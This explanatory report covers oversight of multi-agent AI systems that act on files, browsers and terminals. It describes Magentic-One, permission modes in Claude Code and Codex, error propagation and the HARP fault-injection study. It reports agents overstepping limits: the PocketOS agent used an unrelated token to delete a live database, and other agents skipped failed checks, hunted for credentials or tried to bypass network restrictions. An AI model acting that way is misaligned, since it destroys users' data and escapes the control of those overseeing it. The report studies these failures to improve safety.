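# Safety and Oversight of Multi-Agent AI Systems That Act on Web Pages, Files and Terminals Without Continuous Human Review

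## What are these systems, and what does it mean to run them without continuous review?

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task and pass instructions and results to one another. An *agent* here is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that plans and uses tools to act over many steps. People use these systems to search the web, repair software, reorganise files and run commands on a computer, sometimes for hours without anyone watching. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which a reader can ignore, an agent's mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder, can take effect before anyone notices.

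Definitions of "agent" vary from field to field. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) defines an agent as a system that takes in material from its surroundings, plans and carries out a sequence of steps, calls outside tools or runs code, and updates its memory according to what happened. For safety, the tools matter most. A *tool call* is one concrete action, such as opening a page, editing a file or running a command. The model only produces text. Ordinary software reads that text, performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes this cycle as gathering context, acting, checking the result and repeating. The *transcript*, which records an agent's instructions, messages, tool calls and results,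 is often the only account of work that nobody watched.

In a team, one agent, the *orchestrator*, usually plans the task, assigns parts of it to *subagents* and decides when to stop. Each subagent carries out its part and reports back.

### Magentic-One: one request from start to finish

One of the clearest published accounts of how such a team runs is *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), which describes a Microsoft Research system with five members, most of them running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An Orchestrator directed the other four. WebSurfer operated a browser, turning each request into a single action, such as a click or a search, and then returning a screenshot and a written description of the page. FileSurfer opened documents and listed folders through a read-only previewer. Coder wrote programs, and ComputerTerminal ran them, along with any other shell commands (typed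 instructions to the operating system). ComputerTerminal contained no language model and executed whatever it received, so by the definition above it was a tool, although it was named as an agent.

Fourney and colleagues compared the arrangement to telephone technical support. The Orchestrator had a goal for a web page but could not operate the page itself, and WebSurfer's report was its only source of information about what had happened.

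Their example is a request for a survey and a short slide presentation of the past month's AI safety papers. The Orchestrator first filled in a *task ledger*, a working document that listed four kinds of entry: given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Guesses were listed separately so that the agents could use what the model half remembered without treating it as established. The Orchestrator then read the descriptions of its team and wrote a plan in plain language: find abstracts, download the papers, read and summarise them, build the slides. The plan was a hint that the agents did not have to follow exactly. None of these steps changed anything outside the conversation.

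Work then moved to an inner loop. Before each step the Orchestrator filled in a *progress ledger* by answering five questions:

- Has the team fully met the request?
- Is it going round in circles?
- Is it getting any further?
- Which agent should act next?
- What instruction or question should that agent get?

All five concern progress. Nothing in the loop prompted the Orchestrator to consider whether the user would allow the next step, or whether anyone could undo it. For the slide request, the steps and their effects would look roughly like this:

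| Step | Who acts | What changes outside the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Search for abstracts | WebSurfer | Almost nothing; the websites log a visit |
| Accept a site's terms or fill in a form | WebSurfer | Someone else's website now holds a new entry |
| Download the papers | WebSurfer | New files appear on the disk |
| Read the papers | FileSurfer | Nothing |
| Write a program that builds the slides | Coder | Nothing yet; the program is only text |
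| Install a missing software library | ComputerTerminal | The machine now holds new software from the internet |
| Run the program | ComputerTerminal | The presentation appears, plus whatever else the program does |

Running the program deserves the most attention because a program can do anything the machine permits, and the user can predict little of that from a request for slides.

The Orchestrator also kept a stall counter, which it raised by one each time it detected a loop or a lack of progress. When the count exceeded two, the Orchestrator stopped the inner loop, reviewed what had gone wrong and what it had learned, updated the task ledger, revised the plan and restarted the loop. Every agent cleared its memory of the conversation at that point. The design did not reset the disk, however, so papers and libraries from the abandoned attempt were still there when the team started again.

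A run ended when the Orchestrator judged the request complete or the team reached a limit on attempts or time. The Orchestrator then reviewed the transcript and the ledger and gave the user a final answer or, failing that, its best guess. It was evaluating its own team's work, and insufficient checking was the second most common fault in the developers' error analysis.

All this worked fairly well by the standards of 2024. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that call for browsing, files and code, the stronger configuration solved 38% of the test tasks, compared with 92% for people. When Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simpler one that did no bookkeeping and only chose who should act next, performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. Removing individual agents lowered it by between 21% and 39%. In the logs of those trials, the remaining agents sometimes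 worked around the missing ones, so removing tools may not be a reliable way to restrain a team. Without Coder and ComputerTerminal, FileSurfer read a piece of code and the team predicted its output, which is harmless enough. Without FileSurfer, the others looked for an online PDF viewer, which may be harmful if it means giving a user's document to an unknown website.

No step in the loop required a person. In the experiments, Fourney and colleagues made up for this by isolating the system from the rest of the machine in containers, using imitation websites, restricting network access and closely monitoring the logs. These precautions were justified because agents had locked themselves out of an account during development and then tried to reset its password. The researchers concluded that such systems need close oversight and strict *least privilege*, the rule that an agent gets only the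 access its task needs.

### What has changed since 2024

Magentic-One used a fixed team of five agents, and a task took tens of minutes and dozens of model calls. Current products start new agents as the work requires, and some begin work without a person present.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegates to subagents when a task seems to suit them. Each subagent has its own instructions, tools and context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time), and it returns only a summary to the agent that started it. By default, subagents run in the background while the user and the main agent carry on, and they can start subagents of their own down to a depth limit. If a subagent needs permission for something, the request appears in the user's main session under that subagent's name. If the user grants lasting permission there, it applies to the whole session, including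 the main agent, so a user who means to help one subagent may loosen the rules for all of them.

For bigger jobs, Claude writes a script that launches dozens to hundreds of subagents in a single run. Fourney and colleagues had proposed this idea in 2024, as an orchestrator that encodes its plan in an executable program and follows it strictly. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* explains that Claude ordinarily decides turn by turn what its subagents do next and takes in every result, whereas in a workflow the script makes those decisions and Claude's own context holds only the final answer. Such work takes hours or days, according to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. Magentic-One's problem with fresh starts remains at this scale. Anthropic notes that a workflow agent whose output stalls begins again from the same prompt with no record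 of the failed attempt, while any files it had changed stay changed.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, uses subagents more sparingly. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, current releases enable them by default, but Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. It then waits for all their results and returns a single answer. While a subagent is running, the user can check on it, redirect it or stop it.

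Some agents also start on their own. Claude Code's cloud scheduled tasks, a research preview as of November 2026, start on a timetable, on a signal from another program or on an event in a code repository. They run on remote servers, so the user's laptop can stay closed. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code*, which uses the feature's earlier name, describes an agent that starts at 2am every night, takes the top bug from a list, attempts a fix and opens a draft for someone to review. A local version in Anthropic's desktop app can access the user's files directly but runs only while the computer is awake.

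By default, Anthropic gives the cloud version permission to read from and write to every outside service the user has connected, though the user can remove some. Whatever the agent posts appears under the user's name. In the list of past runs, "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without a reported failure, so a run can have that label even if the agent didn't do the work.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal assistants, keeps its agents running around the clock. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues studied six such agents in February 2026 and described two ways they could act unprompted. By default, a "heartbeat" triggered a run every 30 minutes, in which the agent went through a checklist and dealt with anything that needed attention. "Cron jobs" started particular tasks at set times. An agent could add to its own checklist, so in principle it could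 set itself a goal and work towards it for days. On a personal machine, an agent would by default have had access to all local files, passwords and services, but the researchers ran theirs on separate virtual machines.

The agents hardly ever used this freedom. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even after being told to act by themselves, and people started most of what they did. An always-on agent is therefore not necessarily always busy. But these agents ran on models from early 2026, and later models may be less reluctant to act by themselves.

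### Degrees of supervision

Running agents "without continuous human review" can mean several things, depending on what a person sees and when.

At the strict end, a person approves almost every action. Claude Code's Manual mode shows an *approval prompt*, a request that a person allow or refuse one action before it runs, for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The agent can still read files in its working folder without asking. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends Manual mode for sensitive work.

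A looser arrangement asks the person only about risky actions, which a fixed boundary can separate from routine ones. Codex's Default mode asks the user when an action would go beyond the *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. Users can also write rules that make Claude Code ask before running particular commands, such as the command that uploads code to a shared repository.

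An *automated reviewer* is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's version, Auto-review, as a middle way between frequent approvals and none. With Anthropic's version, auto mode, the person hears mainly about exceptions. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

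Many teams review only finished work. Claude Code has a mode that applies file edits without prior approval so that the user can read the changes afterwards. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight, and its engineers get finished code changes to review by morning. This kind of review can stop mistakes only in work that needs approval before it takes effect, such as a proposed code change. It comes too late for an email the agent sent overnight.

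At the far end, agents act without human review, as in Codex's Full Access mode. Claude Code's equivalent runs everything without approval, apart from a short list of exceptions, and Anthropic recommends it only inside isolated containers or virtual machines.

Plan approval can be combined with different levels on this scale. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and proposes a plan, and ordinarily it cannot edit the user's source files until the user accepts it. The user then chooses whether to check each edit or let auto mode take over. Large workflows have a similar but lighter approval step. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before each run unless the user has turned off the prompt for that workflow. In auto mode, it asks only before the first launch, and a setting that lets Claude decide when to use workflows removes that prompt too.

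In Claude Code, subagents mostly get the same level of supervision as the main agent. If the main conversation runs in auto mode, in the mode that accepts edits, or with no checks at all, its subagents do too, and Claude Code ignores any stricter mode the user has set for them. The user can still restrict a subagent by taking away some of its tools.

Claude Code sessions used to start in Manual mode. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions in auto mode on most of its individual and team plans, partly because users were approving 97% of prompts. By November it had extended this to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, except for organisations under its health-privacy configuration. A new user at a terminal now gets the automated reviewer without having chosen it, though Anthropic still advises people to review sensitive operations themselves. Scripts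 that run Claude Code unattended still start in Manual mode, where any action that needs approval fails unless the developer has arranged permission in advance.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

How much the lack of continuous review matters depends on whether someone can correct a mistake. Fourney and colleagues proposed that agents should distinguish between actions that are easy to reverse, those that take some effort to reverse and those that cannot be undone, and that a system should pause for human input before a costly or irreversible action.

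Some of an agent's actions can be undone and others cannot. On the web, an agent can remove the wrong item from a shopping cart, but it cannot recall an email once the recipient has read it. Claude Code saves a snapshot before each edit it makes to a file with its editing tools, so the user can restore the earlier version, but deleting the only copy of a photograph is permanent. In the terminal, an unwanted folder can be removed with one more command, but uncommitted work, meaning changes that a programmer has not yet recorded in the project's history, may be impossible to recover after a command discards it.

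Whether a change can be undone may depend on how the agent made it. Claude Code's snapshots cover edits made with its editing tools. If the agent changes a file through a terminal command instead, rewinding will not restore the file unless the agent had already used an editing tool on it in that conversation. The two changes may look identical to the user. Backups also affect what can be undone. Lost database rows can be restored from last night's copy, but without a copy they may be lost permanently.

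Anthropic uses a similar idea in its scale for grading harm in real sessions. A fully reversible action inside the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, scores zero. Deleting rows from a live company database scores seven. Irreversible, company-wide harm, such as leaking a company's entire source code, scores ten, the maximum. A backup can't undo a leak because somebody else still has the code.

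Pausing before such actions delays the work when nobody is there to respond. If a scheduled Claude Code run reaches an approval prompt at 2am, it waits until someone opens the session and answers.

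## What harm do agents do when nobody is attacking them?

Agents have deleted live databases, got an account suspended and emptied people's folders during ordinary work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguishes two kinds of accident. In an *overeager action*, the agent tries to help with the task but does something the user didn't authorise, such as using a password it happened to find. In an *honest mistake*, the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource exists only for testing.

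### Two kinds of accident

A rough test for telling an honest mistake from an overeager action is whether the user would have been content with the action if the agent had been right about every file, job and account it was dealing with. If so, the agent made an honest mistake. If the user would still have objected, the action was overeager. For example, an agent that deletes a colleague's folder because it takes the folder for its own scratch space has made an honest mistake, which better information about the computer would have prevented. An agent that knows whose folder it is and deletes it anyway because the disk is full is overeager, and better information would not have prevented the deletion.

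Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour, and the examples it has published from that log show how such actions come about.

Some harm begins with a vague request. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and deleting those would have been easier to undo.

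In other cases, the agent guesses the wrong target. An agent told to "cancel my job" searched a cluster of shared computers, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though it could have belonged to someone else.

Agents can also go too far with credentials they find during a task. One agent hit a login error partway through a task and began systematically searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens, the keys that let a program act on an account. Anyone who holds a token can use it, and the token doesn't indicate what its owner meant it for.

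That search was also a way around a failed step. In another log entry, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. A failed check may be a nuisance or a good reason to stop, and an agent that treats every failure as an obstacle will sometimes continue when it should have stopped.

Anthropic also lists an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. It attributes both to overeagerness, and says the same of an agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction. By the test above, that deletion looks at least partly like an honest mistake. Honest mistakes and overeagerness overlap because an agent that isn't sure what the user meant can usually ask, and acting on a guess instead is taking too much initiative.

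### What Magentic-One's developers saw

The account lockout and the password reset attempt during Magentic-One's development began with a configuration error. According to Fourney and colleagues, the error stopped the agents from logging in to one of the imitation websites, and they kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account. Retrying could not have fixed the configuration. Repeating failed actions was the most common fault in the developers' error analysis. The design may also have encouraged the reset attempt, since it required a team that got stuck to come up with a new plan.

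In another case, agents created a risk by correctly recognizing that a test site was not the real one. One of the test sites was Postmill, a stand-in for Reddit, and WebSurfer only occasionally noticed the difference. When the agents did notice, they sometimes tried to go to the real Reddit to do their tasks there, and only the experiment's network restrictions stopped them. Had they got through, they would have been carrying out test tasks among real users.

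The agents also accepted cookie notices and websites' terms and conditions without consulting anyone, although they refused to solve captchas, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out. Fourney and colleagues were more worried by a handful of cases in which agents tried to recruit outsiders, until the researchers told them not to. The agents tried to post on social media and email textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request to a government body.

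Asking a textbook's author for help is a reasonable idea, but it takes up a stranger's time and speaks for a user who never agreed to it. These attempts all failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts or because a human observer stepped in, not because the agents decided against them. Those were 2024 models, and later ones may behave better, but agents today often have a mailbox and connected services in the user's name, which Magentic-One lacked.

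### The PocketOS database, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account about thirty hours later, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and Railway, the company that hosted the database, replied in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts together give this sequence:

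1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential mismatch.
2. It chose to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, without knowing that it also allowed deletions.
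4. It sent one delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions. The API required no confirmation and carried out the request immediately.
5. The volume held the live database. The backups stored with it vanished as well. The deletion took nine seconds.

This incident involved both kinds of accident. The agent apparently made an honest mistake in assuming that the deletion would affect only staging, and knowing the facts might have saved the database. But even if the assumption had been right, Crane would hardly have authorised the agent to take a domain token from an unrelated file and use it to delete a volume.

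The evidence for the agent's assumption is its own account, so it is uncertain. When Crane later asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed about staging, had not checked whether the volume was shared and had not read Railway's documentation. It also listed the rules it had broken. Crane presented this reply as a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advised caution about such details because the chatbot had reported some of them about itself, and that seems right. A model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the record in front of it, which may not be what led to the action. The reply is better evidence of the agent's instructions, because Crane found that the rules it cited matched Cursor's published rules and PocketOS's own. One of them prohibited destructive git commands (git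 is the program that records a project's history) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the agent would have had to extend the rule to cover it.

In its reply, Railway confirmed Crane's report that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the API deleted the volume immediately. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, and Railway has since added the same delay to the API. Railway also said the agent had decided that deletion was a reasonable step, but it presumably relied on Crane for this, because its servers could record the request but not the reasons for it.

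Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much of the fault was built into Railway's system. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but the process for creating a token did not make that option obvious. Crane also believed that the backups were gone and that the most recent recoverable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate copies elsewhere for disaster recovery.

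On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that the recovery appeared complete. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the loss.

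Some press accounts are less reliable. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, wrote that Anthropic operated Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that PocketOS was using the agent on live infrastructure, whereas Crane described a job in staging. Mallett also reported a 30-hour outage, a figure that probably comes from Crane's "30-hour timeline" of the period since the deletion. By the end of that period, PocketOS's customers were already working again, with large gaps in their records.

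The same request had caused a loss eleven days earlier. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a customer described a database that would not start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer deleted the wrong one through the API, and did not mention an agent. In a second thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee answered that API deletions were immediate and permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. So people faced this hazard too. In the later incident, the agent also decided to delete something during a job that didn't call for it, and searched for a key.

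### 48,000 files through folder links, September 2026

The second case is closer to an honest mistake, but the evidence for it is thinner. It comes from a Reddit post by a developer, apparently called Craig, who was using Claude Code on Windows. The fullest retelling is Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent as saying "I broke something".

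The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of a project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but open a different location on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the agent's script followed the junctions and erased the working project they led to, instead of removing only the links.

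The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer believed the other 48,218 were live project files. The script ran for 103 seconds, deleting more than 500 files a second. It also damaged the local git history, which might have helped restore the files, and the developer admitted having no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The script had already finished when the agent told Craig to stop and read.

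Deleting a stale copy to replace it is a normal way to update a mirror, and the developer would probably have had no complaint if the folders had been real folders instead of links. Someone who read the script beforehand would have seen it delete an old copy, as intended, and would have needed to know about the links to see the danger. As at PocketOS, the agent worked around a failed step, but here the workaround stayed within the task and the error was in what it deleted.

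As Antipov noted, nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The numbers all come from one person's reading of one log, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the Reddit post had since disappeared. Later accounts also differ on the agent's task. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, a summary of TechRadar's story, says the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data and rebuilding a testing environment. The mirror may have been that testing environment, in which case the accounts agree.

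### Other losses in 2026

A personal web project lost its database in July, according to its owner on Reddit. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that the owner had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing databases, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma makes such comparisons in a disposable "shadow" database, which it wipes first. The agent gave it the live database as the shadow database, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. The owner restored much of the content from backups and other sources, but the site still needed unplanned rebuilding.

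Prisma's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database* explains that newer versions of the tool refuse the most destructive commands from agents until a person consents. That safeguard has to recognise which commands are destructive, and a comparison sounds harmless. Once the agent noticed what it had done, it stopped and told the owner plainly, as did the agent that deleted Craig's files. Abdelwahab had written after PocketOS that an agent which makes a mistake tends to keep going. These two agents stopped, but doing so did little good.

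In several other reports, the agent guessed wrong about which files or directories to act on. In Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes another developer who lost 700 GB while testing safeguards against deletion. Non-programmers have lost files too. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the professor also lost a year of lecture notes.

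All of these could happen to a single agent. In a team, one agent can also destroy another's work. *A Claude Code subagent wrote 25 posts into our working tree* (rulestack, 2026) describes a case from September. A subagent had added 25 draft posts to a file in a shared project folder, and all 25 disappeared when the main agent ran a git command that skips a change. This too is the user's own report.

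The most widely covered loss of the autumn may not have been caused by an AI agent. In October the Swedish version of the reality show *The Challenge* lost the edited footage of its second season weeks before the premiere. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* blamed an agent with access to the production server. That claim came from unnamed sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet, according to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it, according to Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, and instead blamed human error and a failed backup, according to Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*. A broadcaster may have reasons to prefer one explanation over another, but so far the only evidence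 that an agent was responsible comes from anonymous sources, and only the loss itself is undisputed.

### Why these cases give no failure rate

Public reports of such cases don't show that agents fail often, or more often than before. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened, and the reports include neither number.

Counts of agent failures based on public reports can be too low or too high. People post about a lost database but rarely about a deleted scratch file or a mistake they fixed in five minutes, so most small accidents never become public. Some accidents that do become public weren't the agent's fault. One developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes, then found that a tool they had built themselves was resetting the folder at regular intervals.

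Incident databases have the same problems because they are largely built from press coverage. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* lists PocketOS as one incident with three reports, which prevents double counting. A separate OECD monitor also has an entry for the event, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its AI-generated summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but Crane described an agent that met an obstacle during the task and removed it without permission. Anyone relying on that summary would probably misclassify the incident as an honest mistake rather than an overeager action.

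The reports don't show how many times people used agents in total, because nobody writes articles about sessions in which nothing goes wrong. Nearly every case above involves a Claude model. That could mean that Claude is more prone to mistakes than its rivals, that more people let it work on their files, or that journalists have come to look for such stories. We can't tell which without usage figures. The reports also don't show whether agents are worse than people, who sometimes delete the wrong volume too.

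Anthropic's internal records are better documented, but they can't be used to calculate how often agents take overeager actions either. To test its automated reviewer, the company collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. Anthropic said the set is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone has to capture and label it. The company also collected 10,000 ordinary tool calls from its employees' work, but this was a separate set, so dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give a rate. Measuring the rate would require checking every action in a fixed batch of sessions, including uneventful ones, by the same standard.

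## How does one agent's error become the whole system's error?

Most of the losses described so far involved a single agent. In a team, a mistake can also spread. One agent writes something false or leaves something out, another acts on it, and the final result is wrong even though every agent after the first followed reasonable instructions. Agents mostly see each other's messages and not each other's work, so the receiver has little to distinguish a guess from a checked fact unless the sender labels it as a guess.

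### Four routes

An error often spreads when the orchestrator accepts a subagent's incorrect report. Suppose a subagent reports that it has backed up a folder. The orchestrator marks the backup as done and tells another subagent to delete the original. If the backup failed, the deletion loses the folder's contents, even though the agent that ran it had no reason to refuse.

Chains of agents have the same problem. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original request plus everything the earlier agents wrote. Later agents can therefore correct an earlier error, but they are also all exposed to it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines the end result, a false consensus, as adoption of a false statement that stays above a set threshold for several rounds. The duration requirement excludes brief confusions that the agents resolve themselves.

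Information also gets lost when an orchestrator delegates. Suppose a user mentions early on that the March invoices are under audit and nobody should touch them. An hour later, the orchestrator assigns a subagent to tidy the invoices folder without passing on the warning. The subagent never received the user's message, so it can't take the audit into account.

The orchestrator can also be the agent that lacks information. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested a customer service team in which only the database agent had descriptions of the database tools, so the orchestrator had to order changes without them. Of its 2,744 orders, 25% ran exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist and 19% used the wrong labels for the details, and the system corrected both kinds before running them. The database agent refused or diverted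 41% and reported back. Only 1.5% ran with a changed value, which is the most worrying outcome because a refused order leaves the customer's record unchanged.

An orchestrator can also pass its own guess to a subagent as if it were the user's order. Magentic-One's ledger listed educated guesses separately, but the Orchestrator's instructions to other agents were ordinary text and did not have to keep that label. Given the earlier request to "clean up old branches", an orchestrator might guess that this includes the shared server and tell a subagent to delete the old branches there. A careful agent might have asked what the user's vague wording covered, but the subagent has less reason to ask because its order is clear. The evidence for this problem comes from how the systems are built, since none of the experiments below counted guesses that became orders.

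A false statement in shared memory can last longest. Shapira and colleagues studied OpenClaw agents that kept their memory and operating instructions in files. The framework loaded these files into the model's context on every turn, and the agents could edit them. A wrong note in such a file can affect tasks that begin long after the conversation that produced it. If several agents read the same note, they will probably agree, and their agreement may look like confirmation.

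### What happens to 99% reliability over 100 steps

Suppose a job has 100 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance of finishing without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so nearly two runs in three contain at least one mistake.

Effective checks make a clean run much more likely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) bases its reliability calculation on the observation that an error gets through only if it occurs and escapes detection. If a check catches 80% of errors and the system corrects them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a clean 100-step run rises to about 82%. In general, with *n* steps, an error rate of *p* per step and a check that catches a share *d* of errors, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

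| Share of errors caught and corrected | Errors left per step | Chance of no error in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 61% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 95% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% |

To make the whole job as reliable as one step, the check has to catch 99% of errors while they can still be corrected. For example, it has to catch a mistaken email before the agent sends it.

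### When the checker makes the same mistakes

The calculation assumes independence twice, once between the steps and once between the worker and the checker. Neither assumption is safe.

Later steps build on earlier ones, so an agent that picks the wrong folder at step 5 of 100 may then do the remaining 95 steps correctly in the wrong place. If errors cluster, then for the same average error rate more runs will have no errors than if they were independent, but the bad runs will be worse. In the extreme case, a 1% average error rate would mean that 99% of runs are perfect and the other 1% are wrong at every step.

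Dependence between worker and checker is more clearly harmful. If both are the same model, they had the same training and may misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Suppose half of the worker's errors are of kinds that the checker also makes and never catches, and the checker catches 80% of the rest. It then catches 40% overall, and the chance of a clean run is about 55%. A developer who had tested the checker only on the other kinds of error would have expected 82%. Checks made when an orchestrator delegates work or a subagent returns it have the same problem if the same model does the checking.

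Shapira and colleagues describe two agents, Doug and Mira, both running on Claude Opus 4.6, that confirmed each other's faulty check. A researcher posing as their owner emailed them, claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's account on Discord, the chat service they used. Both agents dismissed the email as a trick. But they confirmed this by asking the Discord account whether it was still their owner, and a thief who controlled the account would also have said yes. Neither agent questioned the other's reasoning, and one praised the "good redundancy". This is a single case, and the agents reached the right conclusion. It also doesn't prove that sharing a model caused the error, because two people might have made the same mistake.

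Magentic-One's developers encountered a version of this problem when they automated their error analysis in 2024. GPT-4o read the logs of the agents' runs, then wrote and labeled a post-mortem for each. It merged similar labels over several rounds, starting with a random sample of 200 logs, and the developers applied the final set to all the logs. The most common label was for repeating unproductive actions, such as running the same failed search again. The second was for insufficient verification, where the agents marked a task as complete without properly checking the result, and the third was for clumsy navigation of websites. The top two appeared on all three benchmarks.

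GPT-4o also powered most of the team, so the analysis may have missed errors that GPT-4o doesn't recognise. The ranking is now mainly of historical interest, because the runs date from August to October 2024 and today's models are far more capable. The lack of verification still matters for the arithmetic above, because skipped checks can't catch errors.

### HARP: how far does one false answer spread?

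Researchers can measure how far an error spreads by inserting one on purpose and comparing the run with a clean one. *HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated finance company with seven specialist agents, covering policy, customer service, risk, compliance, fraud, financial analysis and portfolio management. A router sent each request to the relevant specialists, and a decision step with fixed veto rules approved or rejected the request. A money transfer, for example, first had to pass policy, risk, fraud and compliance checks. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

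The researchers ran each request twice from the same database state, once normally and once with something altered. They tested twelve scenarios with 100 requests each, and half of the requests triggered the alteration. They scored how far each agent's output differed from the clean run, counting changes in numbers, names, wording and verdicts. Each score averaged a rule-based measure and the scores of two AI judges. *Local harm* is the total score for the agents they had tampered with, and *global harm* is the total for every agent that took part. The amplification ratio is global harm divided by local harm.

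Without any defence, the averages were:

| What the researchers altered | Global harm ÷ local harm | Attacks that succeeded | Severity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 3.91 | 58% | 0.18 |
| Several specialists at once | 1.47 | 69% | 0.30 |
| Context that the agents shared | 1.64 | 71% | 0.33 |
| Delayed changes or changes to memory | 1.49 | 60% | 0.49 |

The single faulty specialist ranked last by severity despite its ratio of 3.91, while the delayed and memory-based changes ranked first. The ratio compares global harm with local harm, and it can't fall below 1 because global harm includes local harm. When the researchers tampered with several agents, most of the harm already counted as local, which kept the ratio low. The severity ranking fits the worry about shared memory, although the top group also included changes that were only delayed.

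The attacks' success rate depended heavily on which specialist agent was wrong. When Rahman and colleagues made the risk agent understate a risk, 88% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 44% for a false stock price and 42% for a redirected payment. They attribute the higher rate to later agents treating a risk rating as evidence about whether a request is legitimate.

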